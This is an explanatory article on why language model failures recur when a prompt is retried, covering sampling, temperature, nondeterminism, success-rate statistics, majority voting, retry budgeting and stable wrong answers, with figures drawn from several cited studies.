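# Why language model failures repeat when retried, and what breaks the repetition

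## How a language model produces an answer, and what a retry repeats

A large language model is a program that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one, and so do the coding tools that many programmers use to write and repair software. When such a system gives a bad answer, users usually ask again. Sometimes the second answer is fine, but sometimes the same mistake keeps coming back, even on the tenth request. Whether it does depends on how the model produces an answer and on exactly what the user repeats.

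Suppose a programmer asks a chatbot to fix a function that crashes. The programmer runs the proposed fix, gets the same error and pastes it into the chat. The chatbot apologizes and returns code that has a renamed variable and an extra comment but still crashes in the same way. After two more failed attempts, the programmer opens a new chat, describes the problem again and gets a fix that works.

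Stellman's *Understanding the Rehash Loop*, an article for the technical publisher O'Reilly, uses the term "rehash loop" for getting the same broken solution again with cosmetic changes. Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide to its coding tool Claude Code, lists "Correcting over and over" as a common failure pattern. It advises clearing the conversation after two failed corrections and writing a better first prompt.

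The two sources explain the pattern differently. Anthropic attributes it to failed approaches filling up the conversation. Stellman attributes it to missing information, with the model reusing what it has until the user supplies the constraint or example it lacks. Neither gives measurements, and the programmer's new chat can't show which explanation is right, because the programmer both removed the failed fixes and reworded the request.

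### Tokens, probabilities and temperature

Language models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the paper that introduced a family of Chinese models with that name, gives a vocabulary of 128,000. The model reads the context, meaning all the text in front of it, including its own earlier output, and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. The usual name for such a score is a logit. A formula called the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

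pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which the user or developer sets. The software then samples one token, meaning it draws the token at random according to these probabilities. It adds the token to the context and runs the model again to get the next one. An answer of 500 tokens takes 500 draws, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of the 500 drawn tokens' probabilities.

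Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens that have probabilities of 99% and 1% at temperature 1, so the odds are 99 to 1. Dividing the logits by the temperature T raises those odds to the power 1/T. At temperature 2, the odds shrink to the square root of 99, or about 10 to 1, and the rarer token has a probability of about 9%. At temperature 0.5, the odds grow to 99 squared, or 9,801 to 1, and the rarer token has a probability of about 0.01%. The same token remains the more likely one at every temperature.

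As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. The formula is undefined at zero, so software treats "temperature 0" as an instruction to take the most likely token at every step, which is called greedy decoding.

A single token can determine which approach an answer takes. If a token with a 99% probability starts a wrong approach to the bug and one with a 1% probability starts the right approach, about 99 in 100 answers will be wrong, even though the model draws each token at random. Most of the other draws affect only the wording, such as a variable's name or whether there is a comment. Two answers can therefore differ in nearly every line and still contain the same mistake, which is why the variants in a rehash loop look like progress.

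Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) write in *Stochastic CHAOS* that a language model implements a distribution over outputs, whereas an ordinary function returns one output for each input. Someone deciding whether to retry a prompt therefore needs to know its success rate, the probability that one fresh attempt succeeds.

### Three things that go by the name of a retry

The habit of retrying comes from ordinary software, where it often works. Microsoft's *Retry pattern*, a guide for developers of cloud applications, covers faults such as a momentarily dropped connection, a briefly unavailable service, or a timeout on a busy server. Such faults usually correct themselves, so the same request is likely to succeed after a suitable delay. The guide adds that retrying may not help with errors in the application's own logic. Systems programmers jokingly call a bug that vanishes when the program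 is run again a Heisenbug, and one that reliably recurs a Bohrbug, after Bohr's model of the atom.

With a language model, the word "retry" covers three different operations.

Resending is the old kind of retry. The network or the server fails before a complete answer arrives, and the client software sends the request again. There is no complete answer yet to judge right or wrong, and the reasoning about retries in ordinary software mostly applies.

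In a fresh retry, the model has finished a bad answer and the user submits the original prompt again, with nothing from the failed attempt in the context. Only the random draws are new. The model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) are the same as before, unless the provider has swapped the model in the meantime, so waiting before the retry doesn't help the way it does when a server is busy.

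An in-context retry keeps the failed attempt in the conversation, as when the programmer pastes the error message into the same chat or someone types "that's wrong, try again". The model then processes its failed attempt again, as input alongside the user's question. Anthropic describes its programming interface as stateless by default, so a developer sends the full conversation history with every request. OpenAI's *Conversation state* likewise calls each text generation request "independent and stateless". Retrying this way can help, since the error message may contain information that the original prompt lacked. It can also do harm, if the broken fix makes another broken fix more likely.

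By these definitions the programmer's new chat was not quite a fresh retry, because the prompt had changed too.

Some bad output will survive all three operations because it comes from a defect in the software around the model, which will affect the next attempt too. In *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) classified 705 failures that users of the open DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models had reported by April 2025. In 239 of these, the system ran but its output or behaviour was wrong. The researchers traced 41 of the 239 to defects in the code that splits text into tokens or handles the special markers that structure a conversation.

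### Why regenerating interrupted answers favours short ones

Even resending the same request unchanged can skew the results toward short answers. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a computing cluster on which a scheduler may interrupt any running task at any moment, including models writing answers for use in further training. The paper calls it "mathematically incorrect" to restart each interrupted answer from the beginning. A long answer is more likely to be interrupted because it takes longer to write, and its replacement is a new draw, which may be shorter and so more likely to finish.

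If the model gives answer y with probability p(y), and that answer is completed with probability s(y), then retrying until an answer is completed yields y with probability p(y)s(y) / Σ p(y′)s(y′), where the sum runs over all possible answers. This matches the original distribution only if every answer is equally likely to be completed.

Grabowski, in *A lesson about retries, hidden in the DeepSeek-V4 paper*, tested this on 100,000 texts from the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The prompt let the model pick at random among three very short forms (haiku, limerick and single-line poem) and one long one, a novel chapter. Haikus made up 73.2% of the output and chapters 11.5%. Grabowski then simulated random interruptions, on average every 31 seconds, which broke off 10% of requests. A typical haiku took 2.38 seconds to generate and failed 7.4% of the time, while a typical chapter took 11.52 seconds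 and failed 31% of the time. The simulated retries reduced the average length from 73.5 words to 59.4, and the number of chapters from 11,499 to 8,919. The formula gives nearly the same share of chapters, 8.8% (11.5% times a survival rate of 69%, divided by the overall rate of 90%).

DeepSeek's engineers avoid the problem by logging each token as the model produces it, so that an interrupted answer can resume where it stopped. Restarting with the same random seed, the number that fixes the sequence of draws, would also be correct if the rest of the system were exactly repeatable, but it repeats work already done. Grabowski thinks the bias hardly matters for most consumer applications. It matters more in a benchmark, because a very long answer may be one that is going wrong, and replacing it gives the model a second chance that isn't visible in the score.

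### Failure attractors

A "failure attractor" is a bad output or behaviour that a language model reaches with high probability from a given context and rarely leaves. The phrase is descriptive, not an established technical term. The word "attractor" comes from the mathematics of dynamical systems, where it means a state or set of states that a system approaches from many starting points and then stays near.

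A model can come to repeat a bad output through concentration or feedback. In concentration, the original prompt alone puts most of the probability on the same bad output, so P(bad | prompt) is high and nearly every draw produces it. In feedback, the bad output enters the context and makes its own repetition more likely, so P(bad | prompt, earlier bad output) is higher than P(bad | prompt). Feedback can occur whether P(bad | prompt) is high or low.

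Suppose, for illustration, that a prompt leads to a certain broken fix on 30% of fresh attempts, and on 90% of attempts once that fix is in the context. Arguing in the same chat then avoids the fix 10% of the time, while starting over with the same prompt avoids it 70% of the time. If the prompt instead led to the broken fix 95% of the time in both situations, either approach would avoid it only 5% of the time, so clearing the chat would not help.

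So a retry in a new chat removes the feedback from earlier attempts but leaves concentration unchanged. Anthropic's advice to clear the conversation addresses feedback, while its advice to write a better prompt, like Stellman's advice to find the missing information, addresses concentration. To tell which is causing a mistake, a user can submit the original prompt unchanged in several new chats. If the mistake mostly disappears, the old conversation was causing it to repeat. If it keeps returning, the cause is how the model responds to that prompt.

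The two can also combine when a bad output is likely from the start and becomes even more likely once it is in the context. Feedback can also occur within a single answer, because each token joins the context as soon as the software draws it. A fresh retry discards such an answer, but the same prompt may lead the model back to it.

### Why "deterministic" is a loose word for this

A language model that samples at random can still fail in the same way repeatedly, and its output can vary between runs even on its most predictable setting. The word "deterministic", which programmers tend to use for a failure that comes back every time, is therefore misleading for language models.

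Greedy decoding often gives different answers to the same prompt, although in theory it should give the same one every time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, reports sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and getting 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

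The cause is a combination of rounding and the way servers batch requests. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change a result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The software adds the same numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, which shifts the logits very slightly. Usually this changes nothing. But if two tokens are at 0.500 and 0.499, as in an example from Joshi and colleagues, the shift can swap their order, and everything after that point may differ. When Thinking Machines Lab replaced the relevant routines with versions that keep the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. Such versions are slower. In a separate test on a smaller model,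 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with the better of two such versions, compared with 26 seconds normally.

Rounding differences are no substitute for sampling, though, because they change which token is chosen only when the top candidates are nearly tied. A change in server load will not make a token at 1% overtake one at 99%. In the Feynman test, the answers first diverged at a choice between two true descriptions of the same birthplace. The effect is larger in reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that small rounding differences in these models' early tokens can lead to different chains of thought and change the accuracy of the answers. Resending a prompt at temperature 0 may therefore occasionally turn a failure into a success, but not reliably.

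Thinking Machines Lab treats this variation as a defect that engineers should fix. Joshi and colleagues object to making identical output the goal, because a single reproducible answer hides the rest of the distribution. Their objection has merit for retries, because a wrong answer from greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step, doesn't show whether the right answer would appear in 40% of sampled attempts or in 0.01%.

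Users more often complain about the opposite case, in which sampling is on, every token is a random draw, and the failure still returns. If 99% of the probability lies on answers with the same mistake, there is about a 90% chance that ten fresh attempts will all contain it. To the user this looks just like a Bohrbug, although one draw in a hundred gives a correct answer.

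## How much a failed attempt says about the next one

When a fresh retry fails, the user has to decide whether another is worth its cost. That depends on the prompt's success rate θ, which stays the same as long as the model and its settings do. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − θ. If the attempts don't influence one another, all n of them fail with probability (1 − θ)ⁿ, so

P(at least one success in n attempts) = 1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ

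If each attempt at a prompt succeeds with probability θ = 0.5, five attempts have a 97% chance of including at least one success. At θ = 0.01, reaching a 95% chance takes 299 attempts. For small θ, a 95% chance takes about 3/θ attempts, so a prompt that succeeds once in a thousand attempts needs around 3,000.

### Why an average success rate misleads

Developers seldom know θ for a given prompt. They are more likely to have an average over many prompts, such as a benchmark score, and using that average in the formula overstates how much retrying helps.

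Suppose half the prompts have θ = 0.5 and the other half have θ = 0. The average is 0.25, and the formula predicts that ten attempts will solve 1 − 0.75¹⁰ = 94% of them. But ten attempts actually solve nearly all of the first half and none of the second, or about 50% overall.

The error always goes in this direction because (1 − θ)ⁿ curves upward as a function of θ, so its average is at least its value at the average θ (Jensen's inequality). The share of prompts that fail every time is therefore at least as large as the average success rate suggests, and it grows as the success rates spread out. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie et al., 2025) compares two imaginary models that both average 50%. One has θ = 0.5 on every problem, and the other has θ = 1 on half of the problems and θ = 0 on the rest. Coverage, or pass@n, is the share of problems on which at least one of n attempts is correct.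 With ten attempts, the first model's coverage is 99.9% and the second's is still 50%.

In the mixture of θ = 0.5 and θ = 0, a failure also lowers the estimated chance that the next attempt will succeed. Of 100 such prompts, about 75 fail on the first attempt: all 50 with θ = 0 and about 25 of the others. A prompt that has failed once therefore has a one in three chance of being solvable, and its next attempt succeeds with probability 1/6, down from 1/4. After five failures, the probability is 1.5%. Each failure makes it more likely that the prompt has θ = 0, though the prompt itself is no harder than before.

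### Updating the estimate after each failure

Real success rates take many values between 0 and 1. A common model assumes that the success rate θ varies across prompts according to a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to θ^(α−1) (1 − θ)^(β−1). A small α puts many prompts close to θ = 0. The average success rate is α/(α + β).

The model is convenient because failures are easy to account for. A prompt with success rate θ survives k failures with probability (1 − θ)ᵏ. By Bayes' rule, multiplying the density by this factor gives the distribution among prompts that have failed k times, and the product is another Beta distribution with β + k in place of β. The estimated chance that the next attempt succeeds is then

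α / (α + β + k)

If α = 0.5 and β = 1.5, the average success rate is 25%. The estimate falls to 0.5/4 = 12.5% after two failures, 5% after eight, and 0.5% after 98. Each failure lowers it less than the one before, and the ninety-ninth hardly changes it.

In this example, ten attempts solve 66% of prompts, compared with 94% if every prompt had the average success rate. A hundred attempts solve 89%, and a thousand solve 96%. For large n, the unsolved share follows a power law, shrinking in proportion to n^(−α). The chance that a single prompt remains unsolved halves with each fixed number of additional attempts, but halving the unsolved share across all prompts takes 2^(1/α) times as many attempts, or four times as many when α = 0.5.

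The evidence for this slow climb goes back to *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), in which Brown, Juravsky and colleagues drew up to 10,000 samples per problem and found that coverage kept rising as the number of samples grew by several orders of magnitude. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (Levi, 2024) fitted the Beta model to their curves for mathematics and coding tasks and found that the exponent called α here was typically about 0.35. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) estimated α at 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on the 164 Python problems of the HumanEval benchmark. At that value, halving the unsolved share takes nearly eight times as many attempts. The same paper estimated α at 0.12 for a coding agent working on real GitHub issues, where halving the unsolved share would take more than 300 times as many attempts, if the power law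 holds that far.

Meir and colleagues show that any distribution of success rates, not just a Beta, leads to the same power law if its density behaves like θ^(α−1) near zero. This is because only the hardest problems remain unsolved after many attempts.

### Correlated in the logs, independent at the prompt

Coverage would also rise slowly if a failed attempt made the next one more likely to fail, so we can't tell from the curve alone which explanation is right. Levi fitted a second model, in which all problems are equally hard but successive attempts become less and less independent, and it matched the data well at large n too.

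Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, separated the two explanations. They began with logs that Brown and colleagues released, covering grade-school word problems (GSM8K) and competition mathematics (MATH). When they pooled all the problems in a benchmark, two attempts at the same problem tended to succeed or fail together (correlation 0.41 to 0.61).

A correlation of that size might suggest that a model which has failed once is stuck. But pooling creates correlation even among attempts that have no influence on each other, because two attempts at the same problem share its difficulty. If s is the average success rate, the pooled correlation is

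ρ = Var(θ) / (s(1 − s))

In the example with θ = 0.5 and θ = 0, the variance is 0.0625 and ρ is 1/3, although every attempt is a separate coin flip.

The same quantity answers the question of how much one failure says. The probability of a failure followed by a success is the average of (1 − θ)θ, which equals s(1 − s)(1 − ρ). Dividing by 1 − s, the probability of the first failure, gives s(1 − ρ). One failure on a randomly chosen problem therefore multiplies the expected success rate by 1 − ρ. Applied to Bay and Yearick's estimates, this gives:

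| Benchmark | Model | Average success rate | Correlation ρ | Expected success after one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-3-8B | 77% | 0.47 | 41% |
| GSM8K | Llama-3-70B | 93% | 0.41 | 55% |
| MATH | Llama-3-8B | 27% | 0.48 | 14% |
| MATH | Llama-3-70B | 48% | 0.61 | 19% |

Bay and Yearick used another released log to test whether attempts remain correlated once the problem is fixed. In it, Llama-3.2-1B answered each of the 500 problems in the MATH-500 benchmark 256 times per session, in five sessions at temperature 0.8. If attempts within a session influenced one another, a problem's success rate would vary between sessions by more than random sampling explains. The extra variation was very small, and the correlation with the problem held fixed was 0.0007 (95% confidence interval 0.0005 to 0.0009), compared with a pooled correlation of 0.401 in the same log. By the formula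 above, a correlation of 0.0007 means that one failure at a problem with θ = 50% lowers the chance of success on the next attempt to 49.97%.

This test covered one small model at one temperature, but a different result was unlikely. Fresh retries differ only in their random draws, so they are independent by construction, as Bay and Yearick note. The measurement is best read as a check that the software worked as intended, and the same reasoning applies to a larger model sampled in the same way.

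Fresh attempts are independent given the prompt, and failures recur because θ, the probability that an attempt succeeds, is low. Ten failures don't change θ for the eleventh attempt, but a user who didn't know θ can infer from them that it is probably small, so the user's estimate of it falls.

Retries are independent only if each one uses new random numbers. A developer who resends the same prompt with the same random seed gets the same answer, unless rounding differences change it. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, shows how a shared seed can also link answers to different questions. In twelve runs that gave every answer its own seed, Ali detected no dependence between questions, though the test could miss links confined to a few of them. When Qwen2.5-7B answered all the multiple-choice questions in a pass from one seed, its answers within that pass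 tended toward the same letters. The mix of letters varied between passes 11.8 times as much as chance would produce, compared with 1.03 times for separate seeds. Ali did not test retries of a single question, where a shared seed has a more direct effect because the probabilities are the same as well as the random numbers.

### Finding a correct answer and choosing one

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, so it is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt that is. A programmer with a good test suite can check by running it. Someone asking for a medical explanation or a numerical estimate usually has no such check and must pick one answer from the attempts. A popular method, self-consistency, picks the answer that appears most often.

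More samples make the vote more likely to return the modal answer, the one the model gives most often to that prompt. If the modal answer is wrong, this is harmful. The simplest case has two possible answers, a correct one with probability θ below 1/2 and a wrong one. Take a vote among 2m − 1 samples and then add two more. The new votes change the result only if the old margin was a single vote and both of them go against it. Let C be the number of ways to choose m samples out of 2m − 1. The probabilities are then:

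- Two wrong votes overturn a correct majority: C θᵐ (1 − θ)ᵐ⁺¹
- Two correct votes overturn a wrong majority: C θᵐ⁺¹ (1 − θ)ᵐ

Subtracting the first from the second gives the change in the chance of a correct vote:

C θᵐ (1 − θ)ᵐ (2θ − 1)

This is negative whenever θ is below 1/2, so each added pair of samples makes the vote less likely to be correct. At θ = 0.4, a single sample is correct 40% of the time, a vote of five 32%, a vote of eleven 25%, and a vote of 101 about 2%. Coverage rises from 40% to almost 100% over the same range.

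With many possible answers, accuracy need not start falling at once. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 30%, one wrong answer has 35%, and the rest is spread over answers so rare that they almost never repeat. A vote of three, with ties broken at random, is then correct 33% of the time, slightly better than one sample. But accuracy must eventually fall. If the most common wrong answer has probability p and the correct one has a lower probability q, Hoeffding's inequality (a bound on how far an average of random draws strays from its expected value) implies that the correct answer ties or wins a vote of n samples with probability at most exp(−n(p − q)²/2), which goes to zero as n grows. Bay and Yearick likewise prove that the vote fails in the limit, which is a weaker claim than that every extra sample lowers accuracy.

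Voting improves on some problems and deteriorates on others, and these changes partly cancel out across a whole benchmark. In the Llama-3.2-1B log, coverage reached 88% with 256 samples, while voting accuracy levelled off at 45% after about 64. So for 43% of the problems, the model had produced a correct answer that the vote didn't select. The gap was smaller for Llama-3-8B on the easier GSM8K problems, where coverage was 100% and voting accuracy was 87%.

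Voting still helped the small model a good deal, since a single sample was correct only about 27% of the time. The model's success rate was above one half on only 20% of the problems. On the other problems the vote got right, the wrong answers were scattered enough that the correct one was the most common. Voting fails when the model's most likely answer is wrong, and more sampling doesn't change that, whatever made the model produce that answer most often. Using a trained scoring model to choose the best sample can do better than a vote, but only to the extent that the scores track correctness.

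### Whether the success rate is ever zero

In theory, θ is almost never exactly zero. Softmax gives every token a positive probability at any temperature above zero, so every text within the length limit, including a correct answer, has some chance of appearing. Greedy decoding and settings that discard unlikely tokens before sampling are exceptions, because they can rule out every correct answer.

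A run of failures puts an upper limit on θ, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, but doesn't show that θ is zero. A prompt with θ = 2.3% has a 5% chance of failing 128 times in a row, and one with θ = 0.5% has a 53% chance.

In *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) wanted problems that a model could not solve, so they kept 1,000 mathematics problems on which Qwen2.5-32B had produced no correct answer in 128 samples. When they drew 128 new samples from the same model with the same prompt, it solved 19.0% of the problems. To rule out a lucky draw, they generated 1,280 more samples per problem, which put the figure at 19.5%. On a second set of 1,382 problems, chosen in the same way from a harder benchmark, the model solved 11.3% with new samples.

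The power law predicts a result of about this size. If the unsolved share shrinks as n^(−α), doubling the number of attempts solves a fraction 1 − 2^(−α) of the remaining problems. With Levi's typical exponent of 0.35, that is 22%. The exponent comes from other models and problems, so the match is only rough, but it suggests that problems with a score of zero out of 128 are not a separate kind. Some of them had low success rates and went unsolved by chance.

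Part of the 19% may be spurious, though, because a language model graded the answers by comparing them with the reference solution. With 128 answers per problem, if the grader accepted one in every thousand wrong answers, it would mark 12% of the problems where every answer was wrong as solved.

A correct final answer can also be a lucky guess. Dragoi and colleagues sampled Qwen2.5-7B on a set of probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. With 8,192 attempts, its coverage reached 100%, meaning it solved every problem at least once. They argue that coverage after so many attempts is a poor measure of reasoning ability, and they propose reporting the share of problems with a success rate above a stated threshold. On a harder version of the same problems, the model kept pace with specially trained versions of itself only at thresholds below 1%, and its score had dropped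 sharply by the time the threshold reached 2.5%.

Whether θ is zero or one in a million makes no practical difference to someone retrying. Labiad and colleagues' 1,000 problems had an average single-attempt success rate of 0.23%, and even at that rate, a 95% chance of success would take about 1,300 attempts. They did better by adding hints from a model trained to write them, which changed the distribution they sampled from and raised the share of problems solved within 128 attempts to 39.2%.

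### How to spend a retry budget

The number of attempts to make depends on what they are for. For a vote, Bay and Yearick recommend stopping within a few dozen samples, by which point the most common answer has usually emerged. For measuring a model's average score on a benchmark, they recommend about two samples per problem. With a pooled correlation of ρ, n samples of one problem carry as much information about the average as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, which never exceeds 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.5, even 10,000 samples of one problem carry as much information as just under two independent ones, so it is better to sample more problems.

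With a verifier, further attempts can keep solving problems, so a team has to choose which problem to try next. Suppose it has a backlog of bugs and a test suite. If it works on each bug until the tests pass, a single very hard bug might use up the whole budget. Meir and colleagues propose a method called Reset and Discard, in which the model tries every problem once, the software discards the solved ones, and the model then tries the remaining ones again.

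The estimated chance of success, α/(α + β + k), falls with each failed attempt at a problem, so the next attempt should go to a problem with the fewest failures so far. Meir and colleagues prove that, when nobody knows the difficulties in advance, no other way of distributing independent attempts solves more problems on average at any budget. The proof holds for any distribution of difficulties, not only a Beta distribution.

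The measured savings are very large, partly because of what the researchers compared the method with. With 164 attempts for the 164 HumanEval problems, Llama-3.1-8B solved 64% under Reset and Discard and 9% when it stayed on each problem until it was solved. On 266 GitHub issues, a coding agent needed 182 attempts to solve a tenth of them, compared with 6,448. But few developers would let a model retry one problem forever. A fairer comparison is with moving on after a fixed number of failures, which Meir and colleagues also simulated for Llama-3.1-8B on HumanEval:

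| Attempts at a problem before moving on | Solved with 164 attempts | Solved with 492 attempts | Solved with 820 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Reset and Discard) | 64% | 85% | 88% |
| 2 | 36% | 82% | 87% |
| 4 | 20% | 59% | 84% |
| 8 | 11% | 31% | 52% |

Moving on after each failure works best at every budget, but once the budget allows five attempts per problem, making up to two or even four attempts before moving on does only slightly worse.

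The verifier doesn't have to be perfect, but its mistakes limit what retrying can achieve. In a simulation on GSM8K, the verifier accepted 25% of wrong answers and rejected 5% of correct ones. Reset and Discard still led at first, but its coverage levelled off at 90%, compared with 99% with a perfect verifier, because it had discarded some unsolved problems as solved.

Meir and colleagues also tried adding the previous answer to the prompt in each new round, with a note that it was wrong. This made little difference overall. With a budget of two attempts per problem, Llama-3.1-8B solved 94% of GSM8K this way and 98% with fresh retries, while Llama-3.3-70B solved 97.5% this way and 97.0% with fresh retries.

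A user with only one prompt to solve can use the same estimate to decide when to stop retrying. Another attempt is worth making as long as its estimated chance of success, multiplied by the value of a success, exceeds its cost. Each failure lowers the estimate, so there is no reason to continue once it falls below the break-even chance. If an attempt costs $0.50 and a working fix is worth $10, the break-even chance is 5%. With α = 0.5 and β = 1.5, the estimate falls to 5% after eight failures. A team can fit its own α and β from logs of past attempts. The estimate applies only to retries of the same prompt on the same model, and changing either requires a new estimate.

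## Stable wrong answers and mode collapse

A low success rate on fresh retries doesn't show whether a model keeps giving the same wrong answer. In ten attempts, it may give nine different wrong numbers or the same wrong number nine times. The repeated number is a stable wrong answer, which occurs when a question has one right answer and the model puts most of its probability on a particular wrong one.

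Mode collapse is when a model keeps giving similar answers to a question that has many good ones. Someone who asks twice for a metaphor about time may get "time is a river" and then the same metaphor in different words. Each answer is acceptable on its own, but the answers lack variety.

Both are cases of concentration, so opening a new chat doesn't remove them.

### What ten fresh answers can show

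Running a prompt in ten new chats shows how concentrated the answers are, as long as the user compares their substance rather than their wording. It doesn't show whether the concentration is a fault. Ten answers to "What is 7 times 8?" should be identical, so the user also needs some way to judge the answers.

| Situation | Ten fresh answers | Are the answers good? | What another fresh retry brings |
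|---|---|---|---|
| Correct certainty | The same answer | Yes | Nothing new, and nothing new needed |
| Stable wrong answer | Mostly the same answer | No | Usually the same error |
| Wide uncertainty | Many different answers | Few or none | A new answer, probably wrong |
| Mode collapse | Near-identical answers where others would do | Yes, taken singly | The same idea reworded |
| Faulty grader | Often the same answer | Yes, but the check rejects them | Another rejection |

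A faulty grader is easy to mistake for a stable wrong answer, because in both cases the model repeats one answer and the check rejects it every time. If a test expects a date in the wrong format, every correct fix fails it. More samples won't expose the fault, so someone has to inspect the test or solve the task independently.

A model that repeats an answer because it is correctly certain can also appear to have mode collapse. Alignment training teaches a model to follow instructions and suit human preferences. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a finding that after this training, 40 to 79% of the questions in the TruthfulQA benchmark each got answers with only one meaning. But TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and many of its questions have only one true answer, so some of that agreement may be an intended result of the training.

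### Wrong answers that recur at particular numbers

A system with "five nines" reliability works 99.999% of the time. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) set out to measure language model failures at this level of reliability and found that the rare failures clustered at particular inputs.

The researchers turned nine word problems from GSM8K into templates whose names and numbers could vary, which gave about 100,000 variants per template. A formula supplied the correct answer to each variant. They collected between 16 and 40 answers per variant from each of three small models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on its low reasoning setting, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. To score a variant, they drew a number of these answers at random and took a majority vote. A wrong or tied vote counted as a failure.

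On a template about a large fish with smaller fish attached to it, votes of 16 failed on 0.061% of variants for Qwen, 0.033% for Gemini and 0.025% for gpt-oss. On a harder template about dice, Qwen's vote still failed on 7.2% of variants.

In several templates, a single value accounted for most of the failures. On a sugar-and-water template, 86% of Qwen's errors occurred when the ratio contained one cup of water, one of 15 possible values. On a juggling template, 82% of gpt-oss's errors occurred when the fraction was 2/7, one of 31 possible values. On a harvest template, 81% of Gemini's errors occurred when the field measured 35 units, one of nine possible values.

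In one template that produces such an error, Jaime has 57 eggs and 7 tables that hold 7 eggs each, and the model must say how many eggs won't fit. The tables hold 49, so the answer is 8. In six of eight attempts, gpt-oss answered 1 because it divided 57 by 7 and reported the remainder, but leaving only 1 egg over would mean filling an eighth table.

The shortcut is tempting because it usually works. The remainder is the correct answer whenever the leftover eggs would not fill another table, which is true for 155 of the template's 200 combinations of leftover eggs and table size. But the model must mostly avoid the shortcut where it fails, since its vote of 16 was wrong on only 0.16% of variants. Kim and colleagues don't establish why particular numbers trigger the shortcut.

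A stable wrong answer is therefore seldom the only answer a model will give. If the success rate for the 57 eggs is about 25%, as two correct answers in eight suggest, ten fresh attempts have a 94% chance of including the right answer. Retrying is worthwhile for a user who can check the answers. Without a way to check, the user will see the wrong answer, 1, most of the time, and a majority vote will select it too.

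Voting over more answers helps separate stable errors from occasional slips. When Kim and colleagues raised the number of answers per vote from 4 to 16, Qwen's failure rate fell from 0.295% to 0.020% on the sugar template, but only from 0.44% to 0.31% on the harvest template. So most of the sugar failures were on variants where the right answer was the most common one, but the smaller vote had missed it or tied. On most of the failing harvest variants, the most common answer was wrong.

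Some failures recur with varying wrong answers. One version of the fish problem requires multiplying 19 by 264, which is 5,016. Gemini got the final answer right once in eight attempts, and its seven failures contained six different wrong percentages. It consistently had trouble with the multiplication, and its varying results showed wide uncertainty, which a user can notice by asking twice.

The sugar template also shows how a grader could reject a reasonable answer. It gives a ratio of 15 to 1 and a total of 736 "teaspoons of sugar and cups of water", and the expected answer is 690 teaspoons of sugar. In three of its first four answers, Qwen converted the cups to teaspoons and got 360. Converting is defensible, since adding teaspoons to cups is odd. But Qwen used 16 teaspoons per cup, and a US cup holds 48, so 360 is wrong whether or not the cups should be converted. If Qwen had converted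 correctly, the grader would still have marked its answer wrong every time.

Kim and colleagues tested small models on grade-school problems and left larger models to future work. They chose their printed examples to illustrate repeated failure, so proportions such as six out of eight are not typical of the templates as a whole.

### When a failure becomes fixed

An answer can go wrong in its first few sentences, or whether it is right can remain unsettled until the last. In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these cases using only the token probabilities from a single attempt, recorded as the model wrote out its reasoning.

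At each token, the researchers computed several measures of uncertainty, such as how widely the probability was spread and how much more probable the top token was than the next. They then trained a simple classifier to predict whether the final answer would be wrong. Its input covered either the whole text or only the opening, which ranged from the first 128 tokens to the first 2,048.

Thoria and colleagues called the pattern committed failure if an opening stretch of the text predicted failure better than the whole text, and persistent uncertainty if the whole text predicted it best. In their account of committed failure, the model has locked onto a wrong path and the later tokens add only noise. They classified 14 of 23 combinations of model and dataset as committed and nine as persistent, counting some datasets separately by difficulty. Llama-3.1-8B was committed on GSM8K but persistent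 on the harder MATH-500.

They report that their predictions held in 20 of the 23 combinations, and that the three exceptions were too close to zero to count as violations. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they classified a combination as committed when an opening stretch did better than the whole text, so all 14 committed cases were bound to match the prediction. They also picked the best of several opening stretches, which made it more likely that one would beat the whole text. The average advantage was only 0.013, on a scale where a perfect classifier scores 1. The patterns may well be real, but the count of 20 doesn't establish that they are two distinct processes.

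The distinction is still useful for retrying because a model that has committed to a wrong path is unlikely to correct its answer by writing more, and a fresh retry helps only if it takes a different path. Thoria and colleagues argue that a committed model can give the same wrong answer every time, which makes agreement between attempts misleading. But a model that commits early in one attempt may choose differently in the next. Suppose a model picks a wrong approach 60% of the time in its first hundred tokens and never reconsiders. Every failure is then a committed one, yet five fresh attempts have a 92% chance of including the right approach. If it picks the wrong approach 99% of the time, the chance is 5%.

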